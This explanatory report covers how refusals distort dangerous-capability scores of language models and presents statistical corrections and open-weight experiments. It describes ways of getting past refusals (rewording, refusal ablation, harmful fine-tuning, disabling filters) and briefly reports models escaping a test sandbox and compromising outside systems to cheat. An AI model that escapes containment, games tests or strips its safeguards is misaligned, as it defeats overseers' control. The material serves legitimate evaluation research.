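# Inferring what an AI model can do when it refuses most of the test

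## Why a refusal says little about what a model can do

A refusal is a response in which an AI model declines a request, wholly or in part. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests for help with things like chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. Companies, governments and outside researchers run dangerous-capability tests to find out how much help the same models could give with those things. These tests are sets of questions or tasks that measure whether a model has knowledge or skill that would make serious harm easier. Refusals interfere with this measurement because a model that refuses most of a test scores close to zero, just as it would if it lacked the knowledge or skill to answer.

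### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and in the process it learns chemistry, programming and much else. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers give the model example requests paired with good answers. They also have people rank alternative answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) to make the highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. When a request is harmful, the example answer is a polite refusal, and people rank polite refusals highly.

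A refusal can also come from outside the model's weights, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. A company that serves a model over the internet can run provider filters, which are separate classifier programs that watch for forbidden topics and cut off the exchange. The user then gets an error, a canned message or nothing.

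This sort of post-training need not erase what the model learned earlier. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The models answered many questions correctly when they had to pick a letter, then refused the same questions when asked without the options. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but a model that knew nothing would guess right only about one time in four.

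An exception is a model whose developers filtered dangerous material out of its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, cites research in which such filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. When a model trained this way scores zero, it does so because it lacks the knowledge, so the score accurately reflects what it can do.

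### Can it, and will it?

The same review uses the word capabilities for what models can do and propensities for how they tend to behave. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics borrowed from the scoring of exams. For a capability, the chance that a model succeeds on a task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

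where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and more ability never hurts. A propensity has no such one-way effect. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower limit and an upper limit, and multiply two of these curves so that success is likely only in the band between them:

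$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, the two b's mark the edges of the band, and A scales the peak to one. The paper's example is attitude to risk, where a model that is too reckless or too cautious chooses badly. Readiness to refuse follows the same pattern. A model that is too ready to refuse fails a chemistry test it had the knowledge to pass. In experiments on six model families, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

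Commercial models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they refuse. Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on WMDP's chemistry questions, which seem harmless enough in multiple-choice form that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, of the kind a would-be weapon maker might type, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three with 10–15%. So o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge on this measure, but GPT-4o was several times more likely to comply. Thirty-nine questions is a small set, and multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows if it finds shortcuts to the right answer, but either problem is unlikely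 to explain a gap of that size.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that, conversely, proof that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. It traces the distinction between the two kinds of test to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues.

### Three ways to score zero

A tester who records a zero may be looking at a model that tried and failed, a model that refused, or a provider filter that blocked the exchange. Common scoring rules throw the difference away. StrongREJECT, a widely used automatic grader, has a language model mark each response for refusal (1 or 0) and for how specific and how convincing it is. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula:

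$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

with specificity and convincingness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Any refusal scores zero by construction. A cooperative answer that is hopelessly vague and unconvincing also scores zero. For a study of safeguards this is sensible, since neither response helps an attacker. For a study of capability it merges the two cases that matter most.

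Blocked exchanges occur even in harmless tests. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, Claude Opus 5 returned an empty response with a refusal code on 10 of 610 conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written in a clinician's voice. Claude Fable 5 did so on three. These conversations scored near or below zero, but there were so few that leaving them out moved neither model's average beyond its margin of error. On a test made of dangerous requests, most of the exchanges can be blocked.

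Some refusals don't look like refusals. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, asked fifteen models to write paragraphs supporting false factual claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of defending it. A scorer who searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count those paragraphs as failed persuasion. Providers can also make refusals hard to recognize. According to a 2026 forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic chose a safeguard for requests about AI research that makes the model less effective without telling the user. A tester who ran into it would see what looked like an honest but poor attempt. Anthropic may have changed the safeguard since.

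### Three invented models

A small made-up example shows what refusals do to a trend. Suppose a developer releases a small, a medium and a large model, and a tester gives each the same 1,000 dangerous tasks. Each model has a latent capability, the score it would get if it tried every task and refused none. The observed score counts refused tasks as failures. The compliance rate is the share of requests that nobody refuses or blocks, and the refusal-corrected score is the average over only the tasks that the model answered. Suppose also that refusals fall at random, so that a model is as likely to refuse a task it could do as one it couldn't. Then

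$$\text{observed score} = \text{latent capability} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

| Model | Latent capability | Refusal rate | Tasks answered | Tasks solved | Observed score | Refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 0% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 400 | 200 | 20% | 50% |
| Large | 80% | 98% | 20 | 16 | 1.6% | 80% |

Going by the observed scores, danger stays flat from small to medium and then all but disappears. Underneath, capability has quadrupled.

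Because the observed score is capability multiplied by the share of questions answered, a high refusal rate also hides differences in capability. At a refusal rate of 98%, a model with a latent capability of 20% would score 0.4% and one with 80% would score 1.6%. The gap in capability moves the score by little more than one percentage point, while a change in the refusal rate can move it by dozens. An analyst who asks which factor explains the differences in observed scores will therefore nearly always conclude that it is refusals, however much capability varies.

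The correction works perfectly in the table because the example assumes it will. Real refusals are unlikely to be random. If the large model answers only the 20 mildest tasks, its 80% score is weak evidence of how it would do on the other 980. Statisticians have formal models for outcomes that go missing selectively. Even if the refusals were random, 20 answers would be a small sample.

In the persuasion study, Dementaviciute and colleagues found a pattern close to the invented one. They measured how often a model's paragraph in favour of a false claim convinced another language model. Scores fell as general capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.57 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). More capable models also declined more often, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Refusal rates, counting both open refusals and paragraphs that corrected the claim, ranged from 12% for a 32-billion-parameter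 model from LG to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that argued as asked, more capable models tended to score higher, and GPT-5.6 Sol convinced its reader 91% of the time, against a median of 63%. The 91% is not a clean measure of latent capability, because the reader was a small language model rather than a person and each model's refusals in effect determined which of its paragraphs counted. But it does rule out the idea that GPT-5.6 Sol scored low because it argues badly.

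Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the study's nine persuasion tests and last on another. It refused every time to play one of the nine, a game in which the model must get its partner to unknowingly say a codeword.

### What "alignment, not capability" could mean

These examples cast doubt on a conclusion that several studies of model safety have reached. *aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark, states it this way: "Alignment strategy, not scale alone, drives a model's safety profile." Alignment here means the training that decides which requests a model will carry out, and scale means the model's size in parameters. A blunter version also circulates, that alignment and not capability drives risk. Whether that version is true depends on which of three questions it is meant to answer.

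The observed score is the right measure for studying why the models people can use today differ in the harm they will help with, because a refused request yields no help, at least until somebody finds a way around the refusal. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared safety scores across developers and found that models with similar results on general knowledge tests differed in safety from one organisation to another. After adjustment for capability, the developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ranks on one type of safety measure and more than half on another. However, 11 of 22 models refused every request in one of the benchmarks, so that benchmark cannot show how those 11 differ.

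Latent capability almost entirely determines what would happen if the refusals failed. In that case, the large model in the table goes from 1.6% to 80%, while the small one stays the same. Refusals do fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production systems. Harm also doesn't always begin with a request that a model could refuse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in July 2026, without any user asking them to, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face to get information that helped them cheat on the test.

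Nobody can predict from observed scores alone what will happen as models grow, because those scores combine two trends: how fast latent capability rises and whether refusals keep pace. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a survey and measurement plan, finds that some safety properties worsen with scale, some improve, and many are flat or mixed. It also finds that most of the closest earlier studies compared only two to five model sizes or mixed unrelated model families. A refusal rate of 98% can rise by only two more points, while the harm from a failure keeps growing with the model's latent capability.

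### Who needs the answer

Developers need to know what a model can do in order to apply their own safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compared the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). A central element of these policies is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the company must add new protections. Suppose the developer in the example had set its threshold at 50%. The medium model reaches it and the large one is far past it, but a tester who counts refusals as failures would report 20%, 20% and 1.6%, and the protections would never take effect. Developers can avoid this by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

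Outside testers often can't test a model without its guardrails. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a released model's guardrails can hide the full extent of its abilities, so tests may miss dangerous ones (false negatives). The remedies they list include access to helpful-only versions and the ability to switch off a provider's filters. Such access is risky, because an unrestricted model could be leaked or misused by a dishonest tester. Testers also have little time. External testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less before its release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

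Mistaking refusal for inability matters most when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, which may remove its trained refusals, and the download doesn't include the provider's filters. Bowen and colleagues therefore judge a model on capability and refusal together. If it has dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, a company may be able to offer it through a controlled service, but open release is unsafe. If it lacks the capabilities, open release may be acceptable even when its refusals are weak, though weak refusals are a warning for the next, stronger model. They applied this to their four models with an illustrative limit of 60% on the chemistry questions. GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release. o1, which had nearly the same knowledge but refused far more often, could be offered as a service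 while OpenAI guarded the weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open downloads, because they scored lower on the questions that none of the four models refused.

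## Statistical methods for outcomes that refusals hide

Dividing the observed score by the compliance rate recovered the true capability of the three invented models only because their refusals were random. Statisticians and economists have long worked with data that are not missing at random, such as incomes people decline to report, wages that people without jobs would earn, and exam questions pupils skip. Their methods also apply to refusals, but each requires an assumption about the tasks the model never attempted, and a different assumption can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

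### What is missing, and why

Let $Y$ be the latent outcome of a task: 1 if the model would succeed when it tried, 0 if it would fail. Let $R$ be 1 if the model refuses the task or a provider filter blocks it, and 0 if the model answers. The tester sees $R$ for every task, but $Y$ only where $R = 0$. Over a whole test, define

$$s = P(Y=1, R=0), \qquad r = P(R=1), \qquad c = P(Y=1)$$

Here s is the observed score, r the refusal rate and c the latent capability. The tester knows s and r and wants c.

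Even deciding which responses count toward r takes some judgement. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and sorted the responses on a five-point scale. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30% of the responses. Another 16% were partial answers that included caveats and left out something substantial. The cautious choice is to count these partial answers in r, because a tester who scores them as honest failures again mistakes unwillingness for inability.

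Outcomes hidden by refusals are strictly speaking missing data, although "refusal censoring" is a handy name for the problem. Statisticians call a value censored when they know part of it. For example, a bathroom scale that stops at 140 kg still shows that a heavier person weighs at least 140 kg. When a model refuses a task, the tester knows which task it was but nothing about how the model would have done. Truncation is worse, because the whole case is absent and the analyst doesn't know that anyone stepped on the scale. Careless reporting can turn missing data into truncated data. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) criticises tests of social bias that filter out refusals before scoring. If such a test also leaves out how many refusals there were, its readers have truncated data.

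The best-known model for hidden values, which economists call Tobit, fits refusals poorly. James Tobin published it in Econometrica (1958). As Amemiya recounts in *Tobit Models*, Tobin was studying what households spend on durable goods, which can't be less than zero. In the model each household has an underlying inclination to spend, $y^*$, and the analyst sees

$$y = \max(0, y^*), \qquad y^* = x\beta + \varepsilon$$

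where x stands for things like income, β for their effects and ε for chance. The inclination disappears from view because of its own size, so a zero is evidence that it was low. Fitted to a dangerous-capability test with refusals entered as zeros, a Tobit model would treat every refusal as a sign that the model would have done badly on that task.

A refusal usually depends on how harmful the request looks. Weidener and colleagues built their prompts in 47 matched sets of three. Each set poses the same kind of design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Across the 19 models combined, refusals rose with each step up in risk, although the work requested stayed the same.

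Refusals driven by apparent harm bias a score only if apparent harm is correlated with success. Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if refusal has nothing to do with the task. They are *missing at random* if, among tasks that share recorded features such as topic and apparent harm, the model is equally likely to refuse tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. They are *missing not at random* if, even among such tasks, refusal depends on whether the model could do the task, for instance because the model detects that it could produce a dangerous answer. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals as missing completely at random, along with network delays and exceeded rate limits, but the matched prompts make that classification hard to defend.

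Missing at random has better support, at least for small models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* grouped the WMDP questions by how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused them in open form, then measured the same models' accuracy on the multiple-choice versions. Accuracy was about the same in every group, with no statistically significant correlation between refusals and correct answers. So on the whole, these two models were about as likely to refuse questions they could answer as questions they couldn't. But picking the right letter is easier than writing a working answer, and a larger model may be better at recognising when its answer would be dangerous.

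### One hundred tasks, two models

Suppose a small and a large model each take the same 100 tasks. Fifty of the tasks look mild and fifty look alarming.

| Model | Mild: answered | Mild: solved | Alarming: answered | Alarming: solved | Refused in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 32 | 40 | 8 | 10 |
| Large | 30 | 21 | 10 | 1 | 60 |

When refusals count as failures, the small model scores 40% and the large one 22%. These scores measure latent capability only if the models would have failed every task they refused.

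**With refusals dropped**, the small model scores 44% (40 of 90 answered tasks) and the large one 55% (22 of 40), so measured capability rises by 11 points. These refusal-corrected scores equal latent capability only if the refused tasks would have gone like the answered ones. Dropping incomplete cases is common practice. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly 40% of top economics papers reported missing data, and about 70% of those dropped observations because of it. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, also drops refusals, but it reruns the analysis with each one replaced by the most common answer to the same question. The rerun is better than nothing, but it tests the result against only one mild guess about the missing answers.

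**Refusals reweighted.** Three quarters of the large model's answers were to mild tasks, which make up only half the test. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each success by the probability p that the model answers a task of that kind:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{answered}} \frac{Y_i}{p_i}$$

The large model answered 60% of the mild tasks and 20% of the alarming ones, so its estimate is (21/0.6 + 1/0.2)/100, or 40%. The small model's is (32/1 + 8/0.8)/100, or 42%. The trend is downward again, by two points. The method assumes that outcomes are missing at random within each kind of task, and it needs some answers for each kind. The result is also fragile here because the large model's one success on an alarming task counts as five. If it had solved one more, its estimate would be 45% and the trend would be upward.

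### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski would make none of these assumptions at the outset. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and that analysts reach for it because it yields a single number. The alternative is to split latent capability into what the tester saw and what the tester didn't see:

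$$c = s + P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\cdot r$$

The data contain nothing about $P(Y=1 \mid R=1)$, the success rate on refused tasks. It could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the worst-case bounds:

$$s \;\le\; c \;\le\; s + r$$

The gap between the bounds is the refusal rate, r. A bigger test doesn't shrink it, because the model refuses some of the new tasks too. Latent capability lies between 40% and 50% for the small model and between 22% and 82% for the large one.

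A rise from small to large is certain only if the large model's lowest possible capability exceeds the small model's highest:

$$s_L > s_S + r_S$$

The large model can solve at most the tasks it answers, so $s_L$ is never more than $1 - r_L$. Combining the two inequalities gives a condition that a tester can check before scoring any of the large model's answers:

$$r_L < 1 - s_S - r_S$$

The right-hand side is the share of tasks that the small model tried and failed. So the bounds can establish a rise only if the large model refuses fewer tasks than the small model tries and fails. In the example, the large model refuses 60 tasks and the small model tries and fails 50, so the bounds couldn't have established a rise even if the large model had solved all 40 tasks it answered. If the large model refused 98% of the test, the small model would have to try and fail more than 98%, leaving less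 than 2% that it either solved or refused.

Heavy refusal also makes it hard to conclude that capability fell. A fall is certain only if $s_L + r_L < s_S$, which is impossible when $r_L$ is large enough. In the example, capability could have fallen by as much as 28 points or risen by as much as 42. The width of that range, 70 points, is the sum of the two refusal rates.

At least one published study has applied such bounds to AI refusals, though to measure consistency rather than capability. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often language models that grade text give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. On passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. The paper reported a range for Sonnet's consistency score, 0.486 to 0.746, instead of dropping the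 refusals and giving a single score, because rewording a request could itself change whether Sonnet answered. Real data suitable for such bounds also exist for dangerous capabilities, including data from a study that asked 32 models for toxin-like protein sequences and from tests of GPT-5.5 by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

Critics usually complain that the bounds are too wide to be useful. Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose an early version in 1954, later played it down for roughly this reason. Manski responds with what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less believable the conclusion. On this view, the analyst should add assumptions one at a time and show how each changes the result. Suppose a tester can justify assuming that the models would do no better on the tasks they refuse than on those they answer,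 because alarming tasks also tend to be harder. Then the upper bound drops from s + r to the refusal-corrected score. The small model's range becomes 40–44% and the large one's 22–55%. These ranges are much narrower, but they overlap, so they still don't show which model is more capable.

Chen and colleagues narrow the bounds further with a "weak shadow variable", an extra measurement that carries information about the hidden outcome but has no link to whether the outcome is missing, once the outcome is held fixed. In partly simulated experiments with customer-service ratings, this made the intervals about 89% narrower. For refusals, the variable could be the model's result on a harmless version of each task, such as the same laboratory technique applied to a safe organism. The tester would have to assume that, among the dangerous tasks the model could do, those whose harmless version it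 solved are no more or less likely to be refused than the rest. The same would have to hold among the tasks it couldn't do.

### Shifting refusals without shifting ability

James Heckman faced a similar problem in labour economics. Wages are visible only for women who have jobs, and women who would earn little may be the ones who stay out of work. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the resulting bias as a variable left out of the regression, one that the analyst can estimate and put back. Carried over to refusals, the model has two equations:

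$$\text{the model answers if } w\gamma + u > 0, \qquad y = \mu + \varepsilon$$

The first describes willingness, where w holds whatever affects refusal, γ its effects and u chance. The second describes the score y as an average μ plus chance. The two chance terms may be correlated, which is how the method allows for a model that tends to refuse just what it is good at. If both follow a normal distribution, the average score on answered tasks is

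$$E[y \mid \text{answered}] = \mu + k\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{p}$$

where p is the share of tasks answered, φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, and k measures how closely refusal and success go together. λ is zero when the model answers everything and grows as it refuses more.

One run of the test gives one average and one λ, and infinitely many pairs of μ and k fit them. The tester needs a second run in which something has changed the refusal rate without changing ability. Economists call the source of that change an instrument. In a large regression, the exact shape of the normal curve can replace the instrument, but the answer then depends on an assumption that nobody can check, because the refusals hide the outcomes that would confirm it.

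A provider filter that the company can switch off is the best candidate for a variable that affects whether answers arrive but not how good they are. Switching it off leaves the model unchanged, so the tester sees more of its work. This could matter a good deal for some providers. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which they attribute to the access path rather than the models' weights. But only the company can switch off the filter, and refusals that the model learned in training remain. A safeguard that weakens answers without notice, like the one reported for Claude Fable, would break the assumption, because switching it off would also change how good the answers are.

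Testers can reword requests to reduce refusals without anyone's permission, but this works well on some models and hardly at all on others. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of the general instructions that precede each request, refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for three models from other developers. Rewording may also change how well a model performs the task. In *JudgeSense*, rewording a question about whether a statement was true changed the verdict more often than repeating the question did, by about 6 percentage points on average. If such changes cancel out, average accuracy is unaffected, but a tester would have to show that on harmless tasks first. Telling the model that it is an expert is riskier still, since that might improve its answers.

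Turning the task into a multiple-choice question nearly eliminates refusals, but it doesn't measure ability on the original task, because choosing among four options is easier. Repeating the request is more promising. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* put each open-ended question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times, and the model refused some of them on only a few attempts. If refusal on a given attempt is random, the answered attempts show what the model can do on that task, and r shrinks to the share of tasks that it refuses every time.

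Suppose the tester in the example rewords all 100 tasks and has shown that the new wording doesn't affect ability. The small model now answers everything and solves 42. The large one answers 80 and solves 46, including the same 22 as before. Its new range is 46–66%, which lies inside its old range of 22–82%. Both ranges must hold, so its capability is between 46% and 66%. Manski applies the same operation to three doctors whose patients have equal underlying chances of survival. If the bounds on that chance are 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, only 50–60% fits all three. The small model's capability is exactly 42%, so the large model is more capable by between 4 and 24 points, whatever it would have scored on the tasks it refused.

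Heckman's formula narrows this to a single number. λ is 0.97 when the large model answers 40% of the tasks and 0.35 when it answers 80%. Its success rate on answered tasks was 55% in the first run and 57.5% in the second, so

$$55 = \mu + 0.97k, \qquad 57.5 = \mu + 0.35k$$

which gives k ≈ −4 and μ ≈ 59%. The negative k means that the large model is more likely to refuse tasks it could do. The formula suits continuous scores and is only approximate for passes and fails, and the 59% depends on the normal curve in a way that the 46–66% does not. No published study appears to have fitted a Heckman model to a dangerous-capability test, so this use of it is an extrapolation from economics.

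The second run also shows the flaw in the reweighted estimate. Under the old wording, the large model solved 1 of the 10 alarming tasks it answered. Suppose that under the new wording it answers 20 more and solves 9 of them. Then refusals were evidently not random among the alarming tasks, and the estimate of 40% was too low.

### Refusal as a second trait

Exam designers have their own approach, item response theory, from which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues borrowed their capability curve σ(a(θ − b)), with θ for ability. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists what the method assumes: the chance of success rises with ability, a single trait governs the answers, and answers are otherwise independent of one another. If all that holds, ability estimates are comparable even between people who answered different questions. Refusals threaten the single trait, because a model's result now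 depends on what it can do and on what it is willing to do. The remedy is a second trait ξ, the tendency to leave questions unanswered:

$$P(R_i = 1) = \sigma(\xi - d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is low for tasks that provoke refusals easily. The analyst fits both curves to many models at once and estimates how ability and refusing go together.

Two models are too few for that, so suppose we also have a panel of others, in which models with the small one's ability solve 64% of mild tasks and 20% of alarming ones, as the small model did. Fitting only the large model's ability to its original 40 answers then gives an expected score of 44% on the full test. Suppose also that the panel models that refuse as much as the large one are on average one unit of θ more able than the small model, with a standard deviation of half a unit. Combining this with the 40 answers raises the estimate to about 50%, and the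 six-point increase is due entirely to the large model's high refusal rate.

The assumption that more capable models refuse more often is questionable. It has some support from the persuasion study by Dementaviciute and colleagues, in which more capable models did decline more often. But developers choose how much their models refuse, so this method would overestimate a weak model trained to refuse nearly everything. *RefusalBench* (2025), an unrelated test with the same name, also found that models' skill at declining questions they had too little information to answer scaled independently of their accuracy. That is a different kind of refusal, but it is a reason not to assume that refusal and capability rise together.

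In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) gave 105 political statements to six language models, some of which they had trained to lean left or right. They used a two-stage statistical model, first for whether a language model avoided answering, then for which way its answers leaned. They found that ordinary language models often avoided taking sides where earlier studies had reported bias. However, their equations use one latent trait for both stages. A capability test needs separate traits for ability and willingness to answer, because a single trait can't distinguish a language model that is unable from one that is unwilling.

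Applied to the same 100 tasks, the methods give these results:

| Method | Small | Large | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals as failures | 40% | 22% | −18 |
| Refusals dropped | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| Reweighted by kind of task | 42% | 40% | −2 |
| Worst-case bounds | 40–50% | 22–82% | −28 to +42 |
| Worst-case bounds, with reworded run | 42% | 46–66% | +4 to +24 |
| Heckman, with reworded run | 42% | 59% | +17 |
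| Item response, ability only | 42% | 44% | +2 |
| Item response, with refusal trait | 42% | 50% | +8 |

Only the two methods that use the reworded run include new data. The other methods all use the same observations, but their estimates differ on the direction of the trend.

### Sampling error

Everything so far treats s and r as exact, but both are estimates if the 100 tasks are a sample of the dangerous tasks that matter. Weidener and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which stay reliable when a percentage is close to 0 or 100. For the refusal-corrected scores in the example, the 95% intervals run from 35% to 55% for the small model and from 40% to 69% for the large one. They overlap so much that the 11-point rise could easily be due to chance.

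The condition for a certain rise needs a margin as well. If the two models had taken separately drawn sets of n tasks, and $u_S$ stands for $s_S + r_S$, a one-sided test at the 5% level would require

$$s_L - u_S > 1.645\sqrt{\frac{s_L(1-s_L) + u_S(1-u_S)}{n}}$$

In the reworded run, the left side is 4 points and the right side, with 100 tasks, is over 11. Confirming so small a gap would take about 830 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this number, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. Repeated attempts at one task help less than the same number of attempts at different tasks, so Bellibatlu and colleagues resample whole items when they compute their intervals.

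Grading errors can also make s wrong, even when the model refuses nothing. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies language models as graders when the true label is unknown. If the graders' errors can depend on each other in any way, the true share of successes could be anything from 0 to 100%, however many graders agree. Checking the graders against outside evidence narrows that range.

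### Would have scored, but how?

The most basic objection is to $Y$, which stands for what the model would have done if it had tried. There are several ways to make a model try. The tester can reword the request, the company can switch off a filter or supply a helpful-only model, and a researcher with the weights can alter them so that the model stops refusing. Each method could produce a different score, in which case latent capability is undefined until someone specifies the method. How the tester accesses the model can also matter. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reached Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that lets a model carry out longer jobs) instead of directly, the effect they were measuring shrank by 40 to 86%, with the same items and instructions.

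Some evidence suggests that refusal can be removed without damaging a model's knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* located an internal signal associated with refusing in two small models and removed it while they answered multiple-choice questions. The letters they chose hardly changed. This is evidence that the models kept their knowledge, but it is less reassuring about long tasks, where slight damage can accumulate over many steps.

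The lower bound assumes that the model would still solve the tasks it solved voluntarily, and a clumsy removal of refusals could break that assumption. The upper bound assumes that every recorded failure was an honest attempt. If the model held back on some tasks without saying so, those tasks belong in r, and leaving them out makes the upper bound too low. The lower bound's assumption is easy to check. The large model in the example originally answered 40 tasks and solved 22. With refusals removed, it should solve about 22 of those same 40. If it solves only 12, the removal has damaged the model, and its score on the other 60 tasks will probably understate what the original could do.

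## Open-weight model families tested with and without refusals

Comparing an altered model with its original is easiest when the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. Researchers can then remove the refusals without asking the developer and give both versions the same test. Two studies have done this for model families that come in several sizes. Models in a family usually share much of their data and training methods, so size is more likely to explain a difference between a small and a large model in the same family than between two unrelated models.

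### Llama and Qwen, before and after

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested six Llama-3 models from Meta, ranging from 1 billion (1B) to 405B parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5B to 72B. These four researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, also compared GPT-4o and o1 on chemistry questions.

Researchers removed refusals in two ways. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, adjusts a model's weights to make it more compliant, but can also disturb other behaviour. Refusal ablation, used in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, deletes the internal signal associated with refusing and is meant to leave other behaviour unchanged.

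The researchers measured accuracy, compliance and quality in each version. Accuracy is the share of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons that the model carries out, according to the automatic grader StrongREJECT. A language model wrote these requests, and a safety classifier removed those it rated safe. Quality is another language model's rating of the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The study also covered chemistry and cybersecurity, where the patterns were much the same.

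Ideally, a tester would pose dangerous requests and mark the replies against expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. They multiplied two of their measurements instead, to get an index of what they call effective dangerous capabilities:

$$\text{index} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

The safety gap is the altered model's index minus the original's. Ablation did not produce a usable version of the largest Llama or the smallest Qwen, so the table compares the originals with versions fine-tuned on harmful examples. The values in the index columns are products of the paper's rounded figures.

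| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: altered | Compliance: original | Compliance: altered | Index: original | Index: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 57% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 67% | 3% | 70% | 2% | 47% |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0% | 53% |
| Llama 70B (3.3) | 82% | 82% | 18% | 78% | 15% | 64% |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% | 3% | 68% |
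| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 45% | 74% | 51% | 38% | 23% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 67% | 75% | 79% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 75% | 43% | 98% | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 82% | 20% | 95% | 16% | 78% |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 84% | 21% | 92% | 18% | 77% |

Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, except in the smallest Qwen model, which lost six points. Accuracy rose with model size in both families, both before and after the removal. Some of the rise among the Llama models may not be due to size, because they come from three successive releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3).

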